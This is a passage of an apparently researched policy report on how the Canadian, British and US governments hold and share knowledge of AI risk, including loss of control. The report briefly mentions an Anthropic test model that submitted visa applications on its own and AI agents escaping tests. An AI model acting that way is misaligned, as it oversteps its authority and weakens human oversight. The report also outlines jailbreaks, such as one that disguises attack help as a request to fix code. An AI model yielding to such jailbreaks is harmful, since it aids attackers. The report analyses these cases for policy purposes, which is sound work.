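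The same problem affected the Ottawa workshop less visibly. The organisers had paired large numbers of developers only with weaker AI, and participants never discussed a world with dozens of superintelligences. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, which suggests that spreading control would make the world safer. But the scenarios with many developers may have seemed safer because their AI was weaker.

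In RAND's exercise, the attacker is a rogue AI whatever the players advise. Smith and colleagues explain that they chose to emphasise loss of control because the potential harm is so large. Still, an official who remembers the surprise may be too quick to suspect a rogue AI when a criminal gang carries out the next real attack. RAND funded this work partly with gifts from donors who have long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

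A vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is, because people tend to judge an event more probable once they have pictured it in detail. The rogue scenario, for example, ends with an AI dismantling the Earth to build solar collectors. Cass-Beggs and da Mota present their scenarios as possibilities and don't say which is most likely. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to plan, and this argument is sound without the scenarios.

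Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, also distrusts estimates of the chance of extinction. In September 2026 he called them "just, like, your gut vibe check", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He is right that nobody can calculate such a probability, but that is no reason to treat the risk as zero. A government can prepare for an escaped AI agent without knowing the odds of extinction.

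Also, only the people who attend a closed exercise learn from it. About 30 people took part in Ottawa, and the public report did not appear until 2026. The report is more detailed than most records of private briefings, but it does not name the agencies that sent people, so outsiders cannot tell which agencies were absent. Before COVID-19, governments had likewise withheld the reports on two pandemic exercises, Cygnus in Britain and Crimson Contagion in the United States.

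Running these exercises repeatedly helps. Girven counts 52 runs of RAND's AGI exercises in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that is roughly 700 places, some probably filled by the same people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND also ran an exercise on AI-made viruses ten times, with 119 participants. These numbers are large for a research project but small for a government, whose officials change jobs every few years and take their experience with them.

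### What the Canadian government did next

The Canadian government has apparently not publicly credited the workshop with any later policy, though some government decisions resemble what participants requested. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. In February 2026 the unit published its own AI scenarios in *Foresight on AI*, which presents them as tools for questioning assumptions.

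Carney's national AI strategy followed in June. AP described it mainly as a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology and get more businesses to use AI. The strategy also promised the public free AI learning kits. These are fairly close to the proposed food guide, although they teach people to spot bias and misinformation and to use AI at work. CityNews reported that the strategy gave the AI Safety Institute $50 million.

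In September, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to develop an AI system designed to be safe from the start. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had mentioned the idea, called Scientist AI, as one way to get advice from a powerful system without giving it wider autonomy. Carney also called for an international "technology stability" body. When asked whether AI posed an existential risk, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, answered, "We take all the risks seriously," which shows that he is aware of the risks but not that he understands them.

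On 5 October Carney named a council of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders to advise the government on AI (Kervin, 2026, *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI*). The council could bring together the kind of people who met at the workshop, but advisers cannot order a company to shut anything down. By early December the government had apparently not announced capability thresholds or an emergency plan for a loss of control, though it may have prepared them in secret.

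## Who holds AI risk knowledge in the British government

Participants in the Ottawa workshop wanted an "AI mission office" that would bring people together. Britain has had something close to that, AISI, since 2023. About 100 people from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies work there, trying to make the best AI models do dangerous things, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They probably know more about frontier models than anyone else in the British government. Several other bodies have some knowledge of AI risk.

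| Body | Main job | Part in AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests frontier models | Sees dangerous abilities at first hand and researches how AI could evade control |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Ran science and technology policy until July 2026 | Housed AISI and kept a register of AI risks |
| Cabinet Office | Supports the prime minister and coordinates emergency planning | Publishes the National Risk Register; has housed AISI since July 2026 |
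| Home Office | Policing, borders and counter-terrorism | Studies criminal uses of AI with AISI |
| GCHQ, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Signals intelligence and cyber defence | Works with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents |
| MI5 | Counters spies and terrorists inside Britain | Its head has spoken publicly about autonomous AI |

### MI5's warning

On 16 October 2025 the Director General of MI5 spoke publicly about the potential risks of autonomous AI. A member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of his remarks. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied on 5 November that the Director General had noted that AI strengthens Britain's national security, but that misusing it or losing control of it "poses serious risks".

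The head of an intelligence service had warned of loss of control alongside misuse, which security officials usually worry about first. Lord Fairfax later cited the warning when he asked the government to act on superintelligence, but Hanson gave a much milder version, without mentioning superintelligence, extinction or any date by which the risks might appear.

Hanson said the Home Office assesses these threats with the intelligence agencies and technical partners such as AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. He first called AISI by its old name, the AI Safety Institute, nearly nine months after the government had changed it, but used the new one two paragraphs later. He also said the work included "ensuring AI systems align with human values and operator intent". Nobody yet knows how to ensure that for very capable systems, as AISI made clear in a letter to the prime minister a year later.

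MI5's leadership was clearly aware of the risk. Hanson's answer doesn't show how well the agency understands it, since he named outside organisations as the source of technical help.

### AISI's mandate and its lack of power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the three executives. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit, and the government has backed it with £360 million. AISI describes its job as giving governments scientific knowledge of the dangers that advanced AI could bring.

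Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* illustrated the institute's focus with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, so loss of control remained part of its job. But an official who saw only DSIT's examples could easily have thought the institute dealt only with crime and weapons.

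AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their models. When its staff find a way round a model's safeguards, they tell the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that developers had fixed many weaknesses that AISI had found before releasing their models.

The arrangement lasts only as long as companies want it to, because AISI cannot compel them to hand over a model. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. Five months later, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. ITPro's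 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by mid-October AISI was again getting major American models before release.

AISI also has trouble learning how AI systems behave outside its laboratory. In March 2026 a legislator asked how it receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan answered that AISI works closely with AI developers and shares its insights with government departments. He named no channel through which a power company would report an incident to AISI. The institute may therefore never hear about an incident at a water company, even if it involved a model the institute had tested.

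### Why AISI moved to the Cabinet Office

AISI belonged to DSIT until Burnham broke up the department shortly after taking office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July 2026, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and responsibility for getting the public sector to use AI. It gave growth, prosperity and the transformation of public services as reasons and did not mention danger from AI.

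AISI's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office put Britain's best-informed AI specialists much closer to the prime minister. It also put them in the department responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. This can help both testing and adoption, because officials who buy AI systems need advice from people who have tested them. But if AISI finds that a model is unsafe for government use, the Cabinet Office will have to weigh that finding against its own programme, so AISI's independence matters more now than it did in DSIT.

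DSIT's cyber security policy work moved to the culture department, according to SC Magazine UK, and its science work went to the business department. Raconteur reported that two departments would share control of a £500 million fund for British AI companies. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that DSIT had "finally got through the trauma" of its creation, and that moving responsibilities again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. On 30 November, four months after the break-up, the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed AISI as part of DSIT.

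### What AISI publishes and what it keeps private

AISI's main public assessment is its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the results. The models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

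AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tested, though protection varied between companies. They needed several hours to find a general way round the safety rules of a newer model, compared with minutes for the previous generation.

These findings are useful to a legislator who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but AISI deliberately left out policy recommendations. The findings also go out of date quickly. By May 2026 AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step corporate network attack that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. AISI can publish quickly when it wants to. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

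The New York Times reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. On a visit to AISI, the newspaper's reporter watched four experts bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, so its readers don't know whether they use it themselves.

AISI has good reason to withhold a working attack, since publishing it would help criminals before the developer could respond. It has less reason to withhold general conclusions about loss of control, which would help criminals very little. Its four-page letter to Burnham, dated 29 November, illustrates this (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and it was public the next day. Outsiders cannot tell how much AISI withholds, so MPs do not know whether its private findings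 about loss of control are more worrying than its public ones.

### Why the experts gather in one place

Few people can find the flaws in a frontier model, and AI companies pay them very highly. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. Some call the job a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI systems, was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

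Most departments would struggle to hire even one such specialist, and not only because of salary. Companies give their unreleased models to AISI, so a specialist at the transport department would have nothing comparable to test. They would also have few colleagues able to check their results. Grouping specialists together makes sense for them and is efficient for the Treasury, but it also concentrates knowledge of AI risk at AISI, even though no one has classified that knowledge.

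Circulating documents more widely would only partly solve this, because a department that receives AISI's findings still needs somebody who can tell which results matter for hospitals or railways. Temporarily exchanging staff between AISI and departments would probably help more, though it would take testers away from testing.

The concentration also makes the government dependent on a few people. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, when she stepped down from both full-time roles for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and as a security adviser. Her holding both jobs had given AISI a direct route to the prime minister, which the government then had to replace. AISI's interim director in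 May, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. By November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

Hiring from GCHQ helps knowledge move between AISI and the intelligence agencies, but it does little to inform Parliament or the departments that run public services. Hiring from AI companies brings in skills the government could not otherwise get, but it may also create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

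Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser on national security, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the government's capacity to gather and analyse scientific and technical intelligence was "inadequate". He was talking about technological competition in general, and mainly about openly available information rather than secrets. He also said that the country needed an audit of its skills because it did not know where the shortages were. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who testified with him, said that Britain needed its own ability to check whether AI systems behave safely and whether they can deceive. AISI does this work, but Finkelstein's evidence suggests that security officials elsewhere in government may not understand the technology.

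### Acute and chronic risks

Risk registers are supposed to pass specialists' knowledge to the people who would deal with an emergency. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It is meant for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities.

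British planners distinguish between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is an event that could begin on a particular day and need an emergency response, such as a flood or an explosion. A chronic risk is a problem that does damage over years, such as climate change, and governments deal with it mainly through ordinary policy. Terrorist attacks and pandemics count as acute. For each, planners get a scenario with estimates of its likelihood and harm, which they can use to work out what they would need, such as hospital beds or police officers.

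In February 2026 a legislator asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no. According to Parallel Parliament, he answered that the 2025 register referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis, Britain's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term challenges, also included them. He added that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which covered the full range of AI risks to the country, including loss-of-control scenarios.

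| | Terrorism and pandemics | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Acute | AI as a whole is a chronic risk |
| Where the scenarios are | National Risk Register | DSIT's AI risk register |
| Lead department | Home Office for terrorism, health department for pandemics | DSIT until July 2026, unclear since |
| Who can read the scenarios | Anyone | Apparently only officials |

Jarvis's answer shows that somebody in government had thought about loss of control in enough detail to write scenarios. But the government has apparently never published DSIT's register, so a hospital manager or a council's emergency planner cannot see the scenarios, and legislators cannot judge whether they are any good. This is much closer to real siloing than British parliamentarians' briefings on superintelligence, which used only public material.

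The difference also affects who is responsible. If a pandemic begins, the health department knows it must lead. But after DSIT disappeared, the government's published list of changes did not say who had inherited the AI risk register. The Cabinet Office is the obvious candidate, since it took over AI strategy and AISI. Even so, if an AI agent spread through hospital computers, AISI would understand the agent, NCSC would understand the intrusion, the culture department would be in charge of cyber policy, and the health department would be in charge of the hospitals. The government could settle in advance which of them leads by publishing a scenario.

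The government has reasons to treat AI as a chronic risk. Much of the expected damage is gradual, including the slow handover of decisions to machines, and no emergency service can respond to that. A made-up estimate of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence could also mislead planners. But they could start by listing a smaller AI risk as acute in the register, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company's network. That would fit because it is a single event with a date, like the one in July 2026.

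### What changed after July 2026

The Cabinet Office added seven risks to the National Risk Register in a new edition published on 14 July, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The department's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* highlighted interference in the democratic process, cyberattacks on water, police and data systems, and "digital resilience failure", meaning widespread technology failures such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. The department linked the new cyberattack entries to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. AI featured in the additions mainly as a tool for attackers, and loss of control was not among the risks the department highlighted.

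Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register, told the public that AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks. In September, after leaving office, he wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to call for a treaty on superintelligence. Warnings from AI researchers that month seem to have prompted his letter, so he may have changed his mind rather than withheld his concerns in July.

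Planning for other emergencies has moved faster. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will simulate cyber and other national security threats in Britain's largest home defence exercise in decades, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. The Cabinet Office is also updating its classified emergency plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004. Either could cover an escaped AI system without the public knowing.

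In October, loss of control finally appeared in a public plan. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services from emerging AI risks, including loss of control. AISI and NCSC had begun to study how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and further than emergencies governments are used to. Ministers would also consider ways to report near misses.

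The October announcement defined loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Seven months earlier, Narayan's reply to the legislator who had asked DSIT for its definition did not give one or say whether departments shared one, according to Parallel Parliament. The October definition leaves out gradual loss of control, but it at least gives departments a common starting point. By early December the government had apparently neither announced a loss-of-control entry in the National Risk Register nor published the AI risk register.

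### The government's reasons and its critics

In March 2026 Narayan defended the government's approach as "long-term" and "science-led", and said that it allowed for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI, according to Parallel Parliament. He also said that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Kyle had earlier made an economic case for testing AI, arguing that businesses will use the technology only if they can trust it. Ministers can also point out that voluntary cooperation has let Britain test more leading models before release than most governments have.

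A Labour politician proposed in LabourList making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and turning AISI into the regulator that enforces the ban. AISI has the expertise, but its staff now learn about flaws partly because companies see them as helpful, and developers may become less open with people who can prosecute them. Parliament could avoid some of this problem by creating a separate regulator, but that regulator would need its own specialists from the same small pool.

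Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, criticised the October announcement as vague. She said ministers had promised to "consider", "explore" and "look at" measures, with "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the hospitals or utilities that suffer an attack, and not to the companies whose AI caused it. If she is right, AISI would gain the reports from operators that it now lacks, but would still rely on AI companies to volunteer information.

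Her criticism also exposes a weakness in the government's evidence-first policy. Much of the evidence comes from companies that can stop providing it, as the dispute over Anthropic's model showed. A legal duty to report serious incidents would make it easier to base legislation on evidence, so the government's own principle supports at least that law. Foreign companies are harder to regulate because, although Britain can set conditions for selling AI in its market, it cannot easily inspect a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

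### How the warning reached the prime minister

When Burnham took office in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Yet AISI's chief technology officer was already his adviser, and within days the institute was moving into the department that serves him. He had better access to AI specialists than almost any other head of government, and no clearance rule restricted it.

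In September Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security, and he gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. But Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, argued that Burnham became "truly exercised" only after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November and the letter from AISI. Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the department. The attack was apparently a case of misuse, but it helped draw attention to AISI's letter, which was about loss of control.

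Ough thought the delay reflected badly on the prime minister. That may be too harsh. The letter described the approach of self-improving AI as a recent change, so an equally clear warning might not have been possible in July.

Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, gives ministers from different departments a regular place to hear what AISI knows. The latest Budget also set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street. Most ministers on the committee may still depend on Narayan and AISI to tell them whether a warning is serious. Andrew McDonald of Politico called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander".

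## Secrecy and AI expertise in the US executive branch

The United States has divided the work of its AI specialists among several bodies, most of them concerned with weapons, intelligence or cyber defence, whereas Britain gathered most of its specialists in one institute. In October 2026 President Trump chose the head of the intelligence agencies to coordinate federal AI policy.

These bodies must protect commercial secrets as well as classified information. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime. An unclassified test result can therefore still be closed to outside scientists.

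### The 2024 memorandum and its secret annex

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a small civilian body in the Commerce Department, became AI companies' main contact and ran unclassified tests. The NSA took on classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, took on those for nuclear and radiological dangers. The memorandum also had a classified annex that covered, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI.

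This division had a practical reason, since a tester can't judge whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing the correct answer, which is secret. But it also separated knowledge of misuse from knowledge of loss of control. Biden asked the civilian institute to test for the abilities that matter most for loss of control, namely whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The institute was tiny compared with the NSA or the Energy Department.

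A month later the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), so that agencies could share methods and test models together. Its first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Treasury, Transportation and Labor departments were not among them, although AI failures could affect banks, air traffic and jobs.

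In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He directed it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples all concern misuse, though they don't exclude work on loss of control.

### Whether officials who expected AGI had a plan

Ben Buchanan was the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, six weeks after leaving office, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He did not love the term AGI but thought it would fit. The New York Times published the interview under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

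Klein asked Buchanan what the government had done about it. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, created the testing institute and issued the 2024 memorandum. It had also required companies to report on their largest training runs, until Trump revoked the order behind that rule on his first day back in office. Klein also pressed Buchanan about people who might lose their jobs to AI, but he could not describe a worked-out programme to help them.

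Government inaction does not show that officials were unaware of how powerful AI might become. Some critics concluded that it did, arguing that officials who believed companies were about to build something more powerful than any state would have nationalised the companies or banned the work. However, an official who thinks AGI is likely but not certain can reasonably prefer testing and reporting rules to seizing an industry, and a president cannot nationalise one without Congress. People also routinely fail to act on things they know.

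Another objection is that "the government" is too large to have a single understanding of something so complicated. A few teams may understand AGI well while most departments have barely considered it. This view fits the evidence better, and it makes the headline misleading, because Buchanan could speak with authority only about the people he had worked with, many of whom left with him in January 2025.

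Klein's complaint about the missing plan is more serious. Outsiders cannot rule out that there were military plans in the classified annex, which Buchanan could not discuss, but the government has no reason to classify a plan for accountants who lose their jobs. The absence of such a plan suggests that officials who expected AGI had planned mainly for the parts of it that resembled their existing work, such as competition with China and the spread of weapons.

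### The Pentagon's two instructions

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee will study how AI could develop into AGI, what rivals are doing, and how people could keep control of such systems. Congress asked for a report by 31 January 2027.

Trump's memorandum on AI in national security followed in June 2026 and required the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster. This is compatible with the earlier instruction, but officials can measure adoption more easily, for example by counting the models in use. The steering committee has to think about systems that do not exist, and its members also have to run the military. The committee's report will go to the congressional committees that oversee defence, so legislators who work on labour or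 health may not see it unless somebody passes it on.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was for a restricted group. About 200 organisations, including the US government, already had access to Anthropic's restricted models, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026).

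On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

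Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reported the company's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. The method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular set of program code and fix any flaws. This harmless-sounding request can help attackers, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and somebody who sees the repair can often work out how to attack computers that still run the old version.

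| Date | What happened | Who knew the government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 June | Somebody showed the government a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards | That person or group, and some officials |
| 12 June | Commerce issued its order and Anthropic switched off both models | Officials; Anthropic had a spoken outline |
| 12–13 June | Anthropic published its own account | The public had one side of the story |
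| 26 June | Selected partners regained Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration | Officials, and presumably the companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | Officials and presumably Anthropic |
| 3 August | Five senators asked what standards the administration had applied | Still not the public |

Officials had a good reason to keep the jailbreak method secret at first. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and publishing a working jailbreak before the company had fixed it would have helped criminals. But Anthropic needed the details to fix it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government withheld written evidence from the people best placed to check it. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and the company may have needed some of them for the repair.

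By 30 June that reason had weakened. Either Anthropic had fixed the problem or officials had decided it was tolerable. The public did not learn which, so other developers could not tell what would get their own models suspended.

The secrecy also left the government's motives open to suspicion. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had then told federal agencies to stop working with the company, the defense secretary had labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had sued twice, alleging illegal retaliation. The June order may have been unrelated to this dispute. Publishing the reasons would have helped an official acting in good faith, because without them outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible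 Innovation, wanted such decisions insulated "from impulse and political favoritism".

Anthropic called the flaw minor and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The warning may be true, but Anthropic had just lost its best products and so had an interest in making both claims. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, so the two sides disagreed more about how the government should use this power than about whether it should have it.

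### What the senators wanted to know

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They acknowledged that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but objected that its methods were opaque and unpredictable. They also argued that Congress had given the executive its export powers and should be told how it used them.

Several of their nine questions were about basic administration: which agencies judge a model's risk, under what legal authority, and how a company can present technical evidence or appeal. Another asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak, a weakness that a company can repair, and an ability too dangerous to release. That distinction would have settled much of the June dispute, since Anthropic thought the case was an isolated jailbreak and the government had acted as if it were an ability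 too dangerous to release.

The senators also asked how the government records model changes that officials request informally, particularly when a company fears an export ban if it refuses. An official can get such a change with a phone call, and if nobody writes it down, a later administration has no precedent to follow and a court has nothing to review.

One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He has better access to classified information than almost any other legislator, so lack of clearance cannot explain why he signed. He may not have known the administration's standards, or he may have known something about them and wanted it made public so he could use it in debate. The second explanation fits the senators' request for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex only if necessary.

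In their letter, the senators wrote more about competition with China than about dangerous AI. They reported that one Chinese AI developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, but did not establish that the order caused the rise. They also noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate its breach because an American model's refusals hindered the work. They cited the breach as a warning and mentioned misalignment near the end, but none of their nine questions was specifically about loss of control.

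The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply. Any reply appears to have been private. Executive Order 14409 had provided for voluntary government review of frontier models before release, but the senators thought it left many practical questions open and wanted Congress to write the rules into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, including existing chatbots, so the force's subject is hard to infer from its name.

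Clayton had held that office for two months. He advises the president on intelligence and coordinates the agencies that collect it. He is a lawyer who set up his firm's cybersecurity practice, chaired the financial markets regulator in Trump's first term and later served as a federal prosecutor in New York, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). He has no background in AI research, so he depends on others to tell him whether a technical warning is serious.

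Three other officials lead the force with him: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group extends beyond intelligence officials, since Ferguson deals with consumers and Kupor with the civil service. But none of them runs the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and issued the June order.

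The force must coordinate federal AI policy, keep America in the lead and protect the public. It must also review how the government learns of breaches and jailbreaks, and recommend better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It cannot create new powers for itself. Clayton emphasized the race, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that a leading America could deal with the dangers better. Some members of Congress had reasoned the same way a year earlier, though being first does not help a leading country that cannot control its own AI system.

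The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, would lead a risk study. Michael took charge of reporting and response, Kupor of critical infrastructure, and Ferguson of law enforcement. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

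Michael's committee may matter most for the spread of knowledge. He is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force had already threatened companies that report late or fail to take responsibility. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This was far less serious than a takeover, but an interagency body took notice of a model doing something it should not have done.

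Even with a reporting system, a company may hesitate to describe its worst failures to Michael's department. The department buys AI for the armed forces, and it has already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and tried to drive it out of government work. Michael could reduce this fear by sending reports to CAISI as well and promising not to use them in purchasing decisions.

The Justice Department formed its own task force in October, partly to act as Clayton's point of contact there. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other unlawful conduct. Prosecutors look for offenders, and there may be none if an AI system escapes without anyone deliberately causing it.

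On 3 December members of Clayton's force met six companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a process for checking that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This last commitment concerns loss of control, though it does not use the term, so the administration has not ignored the problem. But the accord is voluntary, and by early December the force had mostly produced committees, deadlines and requests for studies.

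### A secret warning about encryption

The day before that meeting, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA did not identify the companies or say which methods were weak. The agency did say that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

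Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its own finding that unreleased Claude models had discovered a theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers found that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Within days, the public knew about both the discovery and why it posed no practical threat.

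In *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This may well be right, but outsiders have to take both the assessment and the advice to upgrade quickly on trust.

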